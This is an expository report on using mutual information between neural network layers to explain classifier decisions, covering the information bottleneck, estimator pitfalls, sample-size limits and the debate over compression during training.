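# Mutual Information Between Layers as an Explanation of Neural Network Decisions

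## What layer information is and what an explanation must do

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph or a credit application, into a label. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list on, until the last layer gives a score to every possible label. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but a large network produces a great many of them for every input, and most mean nothing to the person who reads them.

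Mutual information is one way to summarise them. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it comes from information theory, the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Researchers use it to state how many bits a layer retains about the input, the correct label, or another layer. Some offer these figures as an explanation of how networks decide. Whether the figures explain this depends on what they measure and what people want from an explanation.

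### Bits in a layer

Let X be an input drawn at random from a dataset, and Y its correct label. A layer's representation, L, is the vector of activations (the outputs of the layer's units) that the layer produces for X. Since X is random, L is random too. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treated a whole layer as one random variable, without asking what information each unit carries. They thought interpreting a single neuron was practically meaningless, because a huge number of different weight settings perform about equally well.

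Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional entropy, H(X|L), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows L:

H(X|L) = − Σ p(x,l) log₂ p(x|l)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, that is, the average reduction in uncertainty about X from knowing L:

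I(X;L) = H(X) − H(X|L)

It is zero when the variables are independent, and it is symmetric: L reveals as much about X as X does about L.

For example, an input might be one of eight equally likely drawings, one for each combination of color (red or blue), size (large or small) and shape (circle or square). The label is the shape, so there are two classes of four drawings. Before seeing the input, an observer has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which drawing it is and 1 bit about its class.

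Suppose the first layer responds to shape and colour but not size. It then has four activation patterns, each produced by two drawings of the same class. Knowing the pattern leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the drawing, so I(X;L₁) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The pattern determines the class, so I(Y;L₁) = 1 bit. Suppose the second layer then drops colour as well. It has two patterns, each produced by four drawings, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the drawing and none about the class.

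| Stage | Patterns | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| First layer | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Second layer | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mutual information between the two layers is 1 bit, because the second layer has 1 bit of entropy and the first layer's pattern completely determines the second's. In this report, "layer information" means the mutual information between a layer and another variable, whether that variable is the input, the label, another layer or a concept such as colour.

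If the first layer kept size and dropped colour instead, every entry in the table would stay the same. The entries measure how much information a layer retains, but not what that information is about. To find that out, an analyst has to choose a property and measure the layer's information about it. For example, the original first layer carries 1 bit of information about colour, and the altered one carries 0 bits.

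Mutual information has this limitation because it does not change under any invertible relabelling of either variable. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw this property as a strength, since it makes layers of very different design comparable, but they admitted that it has a serious drawback. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary one. If the labels were a random split of the eight drawings into two groups of four, a network that had memorised the split could produce exactly the figures in the table. To address this, they added a little noise, so that the probability of a label depends on how close an input lies to the boundary between classes.

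### What later layers can and cannot do

In a plain feed-forward network each layer receives its input only from the layer before. The label, the input and the layers therefore form a chain, and the data processing inequality applies to it. This theorem holds that later processing cannot add information about the input or the label:

I(X;L₁) ≥ I(X;L₂) ≥ I(X;L₃) …

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;L₁) ≥ I(Y;L₂) ≥ I(Y;L₃) …

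Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) concluded in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that no later layer can recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. For example, a first layer that keeps colour and size and ignores shape has 2 bits about the input, like the one in the table. But each of its patterns is shared by one circle and one square, so it has 0 bits about the label, and later layers can't predict the label better than chance.

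The theorem also implies that the raw input always holds at least as much information about the label as any layer does. So if a network's later layers are better for classifying than its pixels are, the reason must be something other than the amount of information, such as how easily a classifier of limited power can extract it. The information such a classifier can extract is called usable information, and it matters when comparing trained layers. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the raw input is too complex a description to generalise from, and that hidden layers have to compress it.

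All of this applies to the true values of mutual information, but estimates from a finite sample can violate the inequality. For many real networks, the true information about the input is infinite.

### The bottleneck and the plane

The idea that a good representation discards information is older than its use on deep networks. Shannon's theory deliberately left aside the question of which information matters. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about some other signal. For example, a transcript keeps all the words of a speech but has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound, so someone who needs only the words can discard the rest.

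Their method looks for the representation that minimises

I(X;L) − β I(Y;L)

The first term penalizes detail about the input, and β sets the weight given to information about the label. At β = 0 the best choice is to map every input to a single point, and as β grows the solution keeps finer detail. Lower scores are better. For the eight drawings, the raw input scores 3 − β, the first layer 2 − β, the second layer 1 − β, and a layer with one pattern for everything 0. The second layer, which keeps only the information that predicts the label, beats the first at any β and beats the single-pattern layer once β exceeds 1.

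Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this idea to deep networks. They proposed that each layer should retain as much information as possible about the label while sharing as little as possible with the layer before it, which made information between neighbouring layers part of the criterion. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call the resulting theory a bold paradigm, which seems fair. It is a proposal about what good representations look like, and whether ordinary training produces them is an empirical question.

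In the original method, the analyst also chooses the second signal, Y, and this choice determines what counts as relevant. If the label had been colour, the second layer above would be worthless. Most work on networks uses the correct label as Y, but this differs from the network's decision whenever the network is wrong. A person who asks why the network decided as it did is asking about its output. Tishby and Zaslavsky mention information about the predicted output as a third quantity one could compute for each layer, but the standard chart leaves it out.

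That chart is the information plane. The horizontal axis is a layer's information about the input and the vertical axis is its information about the label, so each layer is one point. The drawings give the points (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), a path that runs straight to the left as irrelevant detail drops out. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed such points over the course of training and reported that networks first fit the labels and then compress the input, which other researchers later disputed. They also noted that a single path in the plane corresponds to many different networks, possibly with very different architectures. This is convenient for comparing designs, but it means the chart leaves much unexplained about how one particular network works.

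### Who is asking

People want explanations for different reasons. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, contrasts a developer who inspects the data or model structure with an affected person who asks why an outcome occurred or what could change it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) add operators, such as doctors who use a model's output in their own decisions, and validators, such as auditors. They match developers and validators with global methods, which describe a model's behaviour over many inputs, and operators and affected people with local methods, which deal with one prediction.

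Layer information is global because mutual information is an average over a dataset. A lender's network has the same I(X;L) when it rejects one applicant as when it accepts her neighbour. That figure may be of some use to a developer who wants to know which layer discards most of the input, but the applicant can do little with it.

European law gives a fairly exact idea of what explanation would be useful to a person affected by an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, reports that neither a complex formula nor even a detailed step-by-step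 description is enough. The court was concerned with which of her data the system used and how far different data would have changed the result, and a table of bits per layer shows neither.

In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review of about twenty information plane studies, Geiger (2020) separates tools that explain networks to machine-learning experts from tools that explain networks and their decisions to end users. He places information planes in the first group, alongside work such as the lottery ticket hypothesis (roughly, that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task by itself). He says tools for end users often rely on visualisations, extracted rules or other concepts that a person can grasp, and he uses the terms "interpretability" and "explainable artificial intelligence" for these tools. Geiger sorts tools by purpose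 and ran no tests with users, so his distinction doesn't rule out that a layer measure could help end users. It does imply that showing such a measure is useful to experts isn't enough to show that it is useful to the public.

### True to the network, useful to a person

Two standards for explanations recur in this literature, and they can conflict. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computed to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot test faithfulness by judging an explanation's quality, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that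 highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree.

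Simulatability is how well a person can predict the network's output on new inputs after seeing explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested it in two forms. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal compared people's accuracy with and without explanations, and balanced the cases where the network was right and wrong so that nobody could do well just by knowing the correct answer. People's ratings of an explanation did not appear to predict how much it helped them.

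In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people. Given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A high score is therefore little evidence that explanations help unless it beats this baseline.

The eight drawings show that a statement can meet one standard and fail the other. "The first layer retains 2 bits about the input" is true of the network, but nobody could use it to predict any of the outputs. Someone told that the network sorts by shape and that its first layer discards colour would predict all eight outputs correctly, even though the first layer actually discards size.

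### Four claims

When someone calls layer information an explanation, they may be making any of four claims, which writers often fail to distinguish. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the following sections discuss them in this order.

1. The number measures information. For eight drawings this is a matter of counting. For a real network an estimator has to produce the value from a finite sample, and the result may reflect the estimator's settings or the geometry of the activations instead.

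2. The number describes a stable property of the layer. At the least, it should survive retraining from a different random start. Even an exact value belongs to a layer and a dataset jointly: if nine in ten of the drawings were circles, the information about the label would fall from 1 bit to about 0.47 in both layers without any change to a weight.

3. The network uses that information to decide. The first layer in the example retains 1 bit about colour, which the second layer throws away, so colour has no influence on the output. Information about the label can go to waste too. Geiger points out that a layer may hold everything needed for the right answer while a bottleneck further on prevents the rest of the network from getting at it. To establish use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

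4. People understand decisions better when shown the number. Only experiments with people can support this, and they need a comparison group that sees the same examples without it.

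## Theory and tests with known answers: does the number measure information?

In the drawings example, each layer had only a few possible activation patterns. Units in most real networks output decimal numbers, so the number of possible patterns is enormous or unlimited. I(X;L) still has an exact theoretical value, but it is the same for nearly every layer.

### Infinite, or the same everywhere

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose a layer has one unit, which computes tanh(X) for an input X spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since tanh always increases, each output corresponds to exactly one input. Reading the output precisely enough to place X in the left or right half of its range gives 1 bit. Placing X in the correct quarter gives 2 bits, and in one of 2ᵏ equal slices, k bits. With an exact reading, k can be as large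 as we like, so the mutual information between X and the output is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;L) is also infinite in whole networks, for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem requires that at least part of the input's distribution be continuous. It also requires that the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs, either be smooth with a slope that is always positive, like tanh and the sigmoid, or never stretch or shrink distances by more than a fixed factor, like the leaky ReLU.

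Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even where deeper layers have fewer units. The exceptions are step functions and the plain ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative sum. Both can send a whole region of inputs to one value, so the information can be finite for some weights.

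Digital images have finitely many pixel values, so an infinite I(X;L) is an idealisation for them. An analyst can avoid it by treating the N distinct inputs in the dataset as the only possible values of X, each with probability 1/N. I(X;L) then cannot exceed log₂ N bits. However, almost any weights send N different inputs to N different activation vectors, so nearly every layer reaches that maximum. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a dataset of 4,096 inputs, for which the exact value is 12 bits in each layer throughout training. According to Amjad and Geiger, the value can change only when two inputs start or stop sharing exactly the same activations.

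The first layer in the drawings example discarded size completely. A tanh network would more likely leave a trace of size, say an activation of 0.7312 for the large red circle and 0.7311 for the small one. This difference might never affect an output, but it is enough to keep all 3 bits in the layer.

Information about the label is easier to handle because it cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is finite. But on a finite dataset of distinct inputs, it too is the same nearly everywhere, because an activation vector that identifies which of the N inputs produced it also determines that input's label. This holds for untrained networks as well as trained ones.

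When a chart shows finite values of I(X;L) that differ between the layers of a tanh network and change during training, this variation comes from the estimator. Amjad and Geiger conclude that such an estimate reveals more about the estimator and the dataset than about the true mutual information.

### How estimators produce a finite number

The simplest estimator is binning. The analyst runs the dataset through the network, records each unit's activation, and assigns it to one of a set of intervals, or bins. Inputs whose activations fall in the same bins count as having the same pattern. The analyst then computes the plug-in estimate by putting the observed frequencies of the patterns into the entropy formula. The analyst has to choose the width of the bins.

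Geiger illustrates the effect of this choice with 512 data points from four equally common classes, in a layer with two units. Suppose each class forms a cluster of 128 points. In round numbers, the bin width has this effect:

| Bin width | Where the points fall | Estimated bits about the input | Estimated bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider than the whole cloud | All 512 in one bin | 0 | 0 |
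| Wide enough for one cluster | 128 in each of 4 bins | 2 | 2 |
| Half a cluster wide | 32 in each of 16 bins | 4 | 2 |
| Narrower than the gaps between points | 1 in each of 512 bins | 9 | 2 |

The network and the data can stay the same across these rows. The 9 bits in the last row are log₂ 512, the exact answer for a finite dataset, and Goldfeld and colleagues found the same on the 4,096-input dataset. With wide bins, their estimates rose and fell during training. As they narrowed the bins, the curves converged to a flat line at about 8.3 nats, or 12 bits (nats are the unit when using natural logarithms).

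Halving every activation has the same effect on the estimate as doubling the bin width. In a ReLU network, halving a layer's weights and biases halves its activations, and doubling the weights that lead out of the layer keeps every output the same. The true mutual information also stays the same, but an estimate with fixed bins can fall.

Binning also fails in wide layers. Even with two bins per unit, a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so almost every one of the N inputs gets its own pattern. Geiger cites an image network for which Goldfeld's team used two bins per unit and got an estimate of about log₂ N in every layer.

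Kernel density estimation replaces the sharp edges of bins with blur. It puts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump of width σ on each activation vector, which amounts to adding random noise to the layer before measuring it. If lᵢ is the activation vector for input i, a common version of the estimate is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖lᵢ − lⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

The formula uses only the distances between pairs of points, measured relative to σ. For the 512 points, a tiny σ makes each point overlap only with itself, so the bracket is 1/512 and the estimate is 9 bits. If σ is large compared with a cluster but small compared with the gaps between clusters, each point overlaps with the 128 in its class, so the bracket is 1/4 and the estimate is 2 bits. A huge σ gives 0 bits. The estimate therefore depends on σ much as a binned estimate depends on bin width.

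This formula is an upper bound on the information in the blurred layer, not in the layer itself. Replacing 2σ² with 8σ² gives a lower bound on the information in the blurred layer. Rounding cannot add information, so an upper bound for the layer itself could never lie below the true value for the rounded layer. Geiger notes that in results by Saxe and colleagues, the kernel "upper bound" often lies below the binned estimate.

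Nearest-neighbour estimators don't need bins or a kernel width. They estimate the density around each point from the distance to its k-th closest neighbour, with shorter distances indicating higher density. The analyst chooses k and how to measure distance. Choosing the distance measure is awkward because invertible relabelling can change distances without changing mutual information. For example, stretching one unit's activations can change which points are neighbours. Geiger concludes that these estimates, too, necessarily reflect geometry.

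Neural estimators train a second network to do the measuring. In one version, the second network receives the layer's activations and predicts the label. If q(Y|L) is the probability it gives to the correct label, then

I(Y;L) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y|L)]

where E denotes the average over inputs. With ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. If the average of −log₂ q is 0.32 bits, the layer has at least 3 bits about the label. For information about the input, the second network has to reconstruct the input, which is much harder. Another version, MINE (mutual information neural estimation), trains a network to maximise a different lower bound, using pairs of inputs and activations.

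Here the settings are the second network's design and training. A weak network gives a low bound even if the layer retains everything, so the result partly measures the second network. Later work treats this dependence as useful and calls the measured quantity usable information. MINE has a further problem with deterministic layers, because the true mutual information is infinite and every finite lower bound is far below it. One group, whose work Geiger reviews, added noise of variance 2 to the layer for the measurement. This makes the mutual information finite, but the result then depends on the scale of the activations, as it does with a kernel.

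Lan and Barner (2020), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability*, object to binning and kernel estimates for a different reason. Both assume independent samples, but in a digit classifier the activations for images with the same label became more correlated in layers closer to the output. This objection seems mistaken, because if test images are independent draws and the weights are fixed, the activations are independent too. Their similarity within a class is a property of the distribution that the estimator is supposed to measure.

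They instead redefine the layer's random variable as a choice of one feature among those its units represent. This variable has finite entropy: a layer of 128 units has only 128 outcomes, so the entropy is at most 7 bits. But the next layer receives a vector of activations, which is a different variable, so the redefinition does not justify the usual estimates.

### Information that appears from nowhere

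The data processing inequality gives a way to test estimates without knowing the true values. Later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, so if the estimates rise from one layer to the next, at least one of them must be wrong.

Binning can produce such a rise. Suppose two equally likely inputs give activations of 0.1 and 0.2 in one layer, and the next layer multiplies them by ten. With bins 0.5 wide, both first-layer activations fall into the same bin, so the measured information is 0 bits. The second-layer activations are 1 and 2, which fall into different bins, so the measured information is 1 bit. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the second layer computes its activations from the exact values 0.1 and 0.2. Only the analyst's copy is rounded, so the rounded layers do not form a chain.

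Geiger describes a network whose hidden layers had 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. Throughout training, the estimated information about the input was higher in the fourth hidden layer, which had twelve units, than in the third, which had two. The estimate was higher because twelve units have more possible bin patterns than two. With ten bins per unit, for instance, two units allow 100 patterns, which caps the estimate at 6.6 bits, while twelve units allow a trillion.

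The same mechanism casts doubt on estimates that do obey the inequality. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, and its estimates fell from layer to layer, as true values should under the theorem. Geiger suggests that the narrowing widths alone may explain this decline.

Another inequality, I(X;L) ≥ I(Y;L), holds for the true values because the label reaches the layer only through the input, but the estimates in some published charts violate it. The estimated information about the label can exceed the estimated information about the input if the analyst uses a wider kernel for one estimate than for the other.

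### Checking the label axis against accuracy

Information about the label is finite, so estimates of it could in principle be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum information about the label that a network's layers must contain for it to classify as accurately as it does, so any estimate below that minimum is wrong.

Let there be M equally common classes, let Ŷ be the network's output label, and let e be its error rate. Someone who knows Ŷ still has some uncertainty about Y. Part of it is whether the network made an error, which is worth at most

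h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. If it made no error, Y equals Ŷ and nothing else is uncertain. If it did, which happens with probability e, then Y is one of the M − 1 other classes, and finding out which one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Altogether,

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

The network computes Ŷ from the layer, so the layer has at least as much information about Y as Ŷ has. As H(Y) is log₂ M,

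I(Y;L) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi (2018), in *Dissecting Deep Learning Networks*, trained three networks to recognise handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and used a kernel density estimator to chart the information in their layers. Their fully connected network was 96.93% accurate, so e = 0.0307. With ten classes, the minimum is 3.322 − 0.198 − 0.097, or about 3.03 bits. Geiger reads the published estimate for its last layer as about 1 bit. The same calculation is possible for the other two networks:

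| Network | Accuracy | Minimum bits about the label | Published estimate for the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 96.93% | 3.03 | About 1 |
| LeNet | 99.22% | 3.23 | About 2 |
| DenseNet | 99.23% | 3.23 | About 3 |

(MNIST's classes are not perfectly balanced, but they are close enough that this hardly matters.)

All three estimates are below the minimum, and the ranking is also a problem. The true values must lie between that minimum and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so LeNet and DenseNet can differ by no more than about 0.1 bits. Their estimates in the chart are roughly 1 bit apart, so most of that gap can't be a difference in information about the digits. Geiger suggests that the kernel was too wide. Fang and colleagues had interpreted DenseNet's higher value as a sign that its representation was more informative, and argued that mutual information magnifies differences that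 accuracy hardly shows.

Passing the Fano check does not show that an estimate is correct. The estimate in the last row of the 512-point table is the full 2 bits about the label, and it would be 2 bits even if someone had assigned the labels at random, because every point has its own bin. Better networks also do not reliably have higher estimates. Geiger cites a comparison in which the output of a three-layer network had a higher binned estimate than that of a much more accurate six-layer image network.

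### How many samples a layer needs

Choosing a better bin width would not solve the problem of sample size. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) isolates this problem by using networks whose measured hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of such units has a finite number of possible patterns, so no binning is necessary, and I(X;L) is the entropy of those patterns. The only remaining error comes from estimating the patterns' frequencies from a limited sample.

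They first tested the plug-in estimate on artificial data with known entropy. They generated 1,000 samples of D independent, fair random bits, for D from 1 to 20, and repeated this 20 times. The true entropy is D bits. The estimates followed the true values for small D, fell short from about seven or eight bits on, and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits, because 1,000 samples can contain at most 1,000 different patterns. Once nearly every sample has a different pattern, the estimate has reached its ceiling and gives no further information about the layer.

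Theory about how fast the plug-in estimate converges gives similar limits. A validation set of about 800 samples, the usual size for the 4,096-input dataset, is enough for a binary layer of roughly seven units, and the 10,000 test images of MNIST are enough for roughly ten. Each additional unit doubles the number of possible patterns, so even a much larger dataset allows only a few more units.

These limits rule out much earlier work that seemed safe because its networks were discrete. Nothnagel and Geiger mention a study of binary layers with 20 units. Such a layer has about a million possible patterns, but by their count the study used 60,000 training and test images. Another study rounded activations to 8 bits. A layer of eight such units has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate would take around 10³⁵ samples.

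A trained layer may use only a small fraction of its possible patterns, in which case far fewer samples would be enough. Nothnagel and Geiger accept this, but nobody knows in advance how many patterns a layer uses. In the studies they criticise, the estimates were close to log₂ N, at least for early layers and early in training, which suggests that the estimates had reached their upper limit. Nothnagel and Geiger think that better estimators could handle slightly wider layers, but not contemporary networks with the usual datasets.

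### Making the true value finite

There are two main ways to give I(X;L) a finite value worth estimating, and both change the network rather than the estimator.

One option is to make the activations discrete, as in the binary networks. Unlike ordinary binning, this rounding is part of the network's computation. The next layer receives only the rounded values, so whatever the rounding removes is lost. The data processing inequality holds for the discrete layers, and shrinking or clustering cannot be mistaken for a loss of information. Geiger describes small binary networks with random units for which the researchers could calculate the mutual information exactly, without estimating it. Any classifier's final answer is also discrete. For M classes, its information about the input is at most log₂ M bits and is easy to estimate, but that estimate can't be used to learn about the hidden layers.

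The other way is to add noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation β, to the output of every hidden unit during both training and use. Variations smaller than the noise no longer reach the next layer, so I(X;L) is finite and depends on the weights. They found that moderate noise does little harm to a digit classifier. The classifier made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2, and about 2,200 at β = 0.5. For small β, the internal representations also stayed similar to those of the network without noise.

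To estimate the information, they compute two entropies. One is the entropy of the noisy layer over the whole dataset. The other is its entropy for a single input, which they obtain by running that input through the network many times with fresh noise, and then average over inputs. The difference between the two is the mutual information. Unlike the estimators for deterministic layers, this method comes with a proven limit on its error for a given number of samples n:

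expected error ≤ [8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/β²)] / (4√n)

Here c is a constant and d is the number of units in the layer. The term cᵈ grows exponentially with the width of the layer, and they cite a proof that no good estimator can avoid this. According to the theorem, keeping the error in one of their charts to about a tenth of the vertical scale would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. That check is sensible and much better than what most earlier work had, but the theorem does not guarantee that level of accuracy with 4 million samples.

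The value also depends on β, but this is less of a problem than dependence on a bin width, because β is part of the network and anyone can check its effect on the outputs. Most networks in use have no such noise, so for them the result is at best an approximation based on a similar network.

Some researchers make layers random and train them to limit the information they carry about the input. In the variational information bottleneck, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review, a layer produces a Gaussian cloud of possible activations for each input, and training penalises an upper bound on I(X;L). With a two-dimensional layer and a moderate penalty, such a network still had an error rate of only 3.44% on MNIST. With a much stronger penalty, the classes overlapped. Amjad and Geiger argue that such methods work well because of the randomness and the replacement objectives, not because of the bottleneck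 principle itself, whose original objective is unusable for deterministic networks.

### Measuring clusters instead

The noisy networks also helped explain what the older charts show. Goldfeld and colleagues give the example of one tanh unit with four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, an observer can tell all four inputs apart, and the information is 2 bits. If training pushes the first three outputs so close together that noise blurs them into one, only two cases remain, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the information falls to 0.81 bits. In their larger networks too, the information fell when clustering increased and rose when it decreased.

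They then showed that deterministic networks also pull inputs of the same class together during training, and that binned estimates track this clustering. Geiger extends this to most other estimators and adds that the activations as a whole may shrink into a smaller region. He calls both effects geometric compression. In a deterministic tanh network, a falling estimate reflects geometric compression, since the true information does not fall.

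The estimates can still be used as measures of geometry. *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis* (Basirat, Geiger and Roth, 2021) proposes keeping the information plane but interpreting its horizontal axis as the size of the cloud of activations relative to the bins. The estimate measures absolute size when the bins are fixed, but when they are adaptive, which the paper implements by setting them to a tenth of each unit's current range, it depends on clustering and not on overall scale.

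One experiment tested whether a fall in estimated mutual information means that a network has learned to discard details of its input. It used digit classifiers with a two-unit layer, whose activations could be plotted directly. When training included a penalty on large weights, the cloud of activations shrank from about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7, and the estimate with fixed bins fell. In a run without the penalty, the cloud grew from about 45 by 36 to about 88 by 116. Accuracy was nearly the same in both settings, at 96.62% and 96.42%. The plots show that the activations became smaller in the run with the penalty, so the fall in the estimate is not enough to show that the network had learned to discard details of the images.

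The geometric reading seems right, and clustering may be more useful to know about than mutual information. Amjad and Geiger construct pairs of networks whose outputs have identical information about the input and the label. A simple threshold separates the classes in one network's outputs, while the other's require a much more complicated rule. True mutual information ignores distance, so it cannot distinguish the two networks. Binned estimates sometimes can, but only because they estimate mutual information poorly. If clustering is the quantity of interest, reporting distances within and between classes would be clearer than labeling the axis in bits about the input.

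Geiger argues that information planes made with different estimators show different things even if their axes have the same labels. If one study reports that a network compresses its input and another reports that it does not, they therefore contradict each other only if they measured compression in the same way.

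## Observing networks during training

Information estimates became famous because of how they change while a network learns. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the layers of small networks in the information plane throughout training and saw a pattern that they thought could explain why deep learning works.

### Fitting, then compression

Each input in their artificial task had 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 possible inputs. Rotating the sphere didn't change the chance of each label. Inputs that are rotations of each other form a group, and there are 64 groups, so a network needs at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the input to predict the label as well as possible.

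Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 tanh networks, whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each network started from different random weights and learned from a different random sample of the inputs. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient (how the error changes with each weight) on a small batch of training examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats with the next batch. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. To estimate each layer's information about the input and the label, they sorted every unit's activations into 30 bins.

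When the training samples covered 85% of the inputs, the estimates changed in two phases. The layers' information about the label rose quickly over the first few hundred epochs, and their information about the input then fell slowly over thousands more. The 50 networks took similar paths and ended near the same points.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the slow fall in I(X;L) to the noise in SGD. Early in training, the gradients from different batches largely agreed, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient was much smaller than the variation between batches, and the weights mostly wandered at random among settings with low training error. They argued that this wandering maximises the conditional entropy H(X|L). As H(X) stays the same, I(X;L) has to fall.

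The same argument gave them a reason for using many layers. Networks with one hidden layer had not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six needed about 400. Suppose compressing by c units through random wandering takes eᶜ steps. A single layer that compresses by 5 units then needs about 148 steps, but five layers that compress by 1 unit each need about 14 in total.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's boldest claim was about generalisation, which is how well a network performs on inputs it did not train on. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. If they were right, a chart with two axes would show why deep learning succeeds. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training examples, and no complete theory explained why they usually learn something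 more general.

In the Quanta Magazine article *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, Wolchover (2017) presented the idea as helping to explain the puzzling success of current algorithms, and perhaps also how human brains learn. By the time of Geiger's review, the original paper had more than 700 citations but had not yet passed peer review.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that researchers should verify the two phases on larger problems. For MNIST, they looked only at the gradients, found the same change from steady movement to noise, and argued that this change was enough for compression to occur.

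### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested the claims that training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of SGD causes compression. They concluded that none of these is true in general.

"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" used the original code from "Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" to reproduce its chart, in which the estimated information about the input rises and then falls in tanh layers. It then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activation. The estimate rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU when measured with a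 kernel estimator.

A single unit is enough to see why. Let X follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, let the unit compute tanh(wX), and sort its output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1:

| Weight w | Where the activations fall | Estimated bits about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | The two middle bins | 1 |
| 1 | All 30 bins, fairly evenly | About 4.9 |
| Very large | Almost all in the two outermost bins | About 1 |

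Weights usually grow during training, so the tanh unit's estimate rises and then falls. The unit loses no information in the last row, because tanh is invertible for any nonzero weight. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs and spreads the other half over more bins of fixed width as w grows, so its estimate keeps rising.

The two groups argued about this publicly while the critique was under review for a conference. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, the original authors replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. More estimates could hardly settle the dispute, because the mutual information in tanh networks had no finite true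 value.

Compression can occur without saturation at both ends. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the estimator to the activations and found that some ReLU networks compressed and others did not. Some compressed before they fitted the labels, or without any fitting phase afterwards. The average over 50 random starts showed no distinct phases. Several other activation functions that do not saturate, such as ELU and Swish, also produced compression.

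The path through the plane seems to be a stable property of a network's design for the small tanh networks, whose paths were similar enough to average. For ReLU networks on the same task, the path depends on the random initialization, so an average curve may not resemble any individual network.
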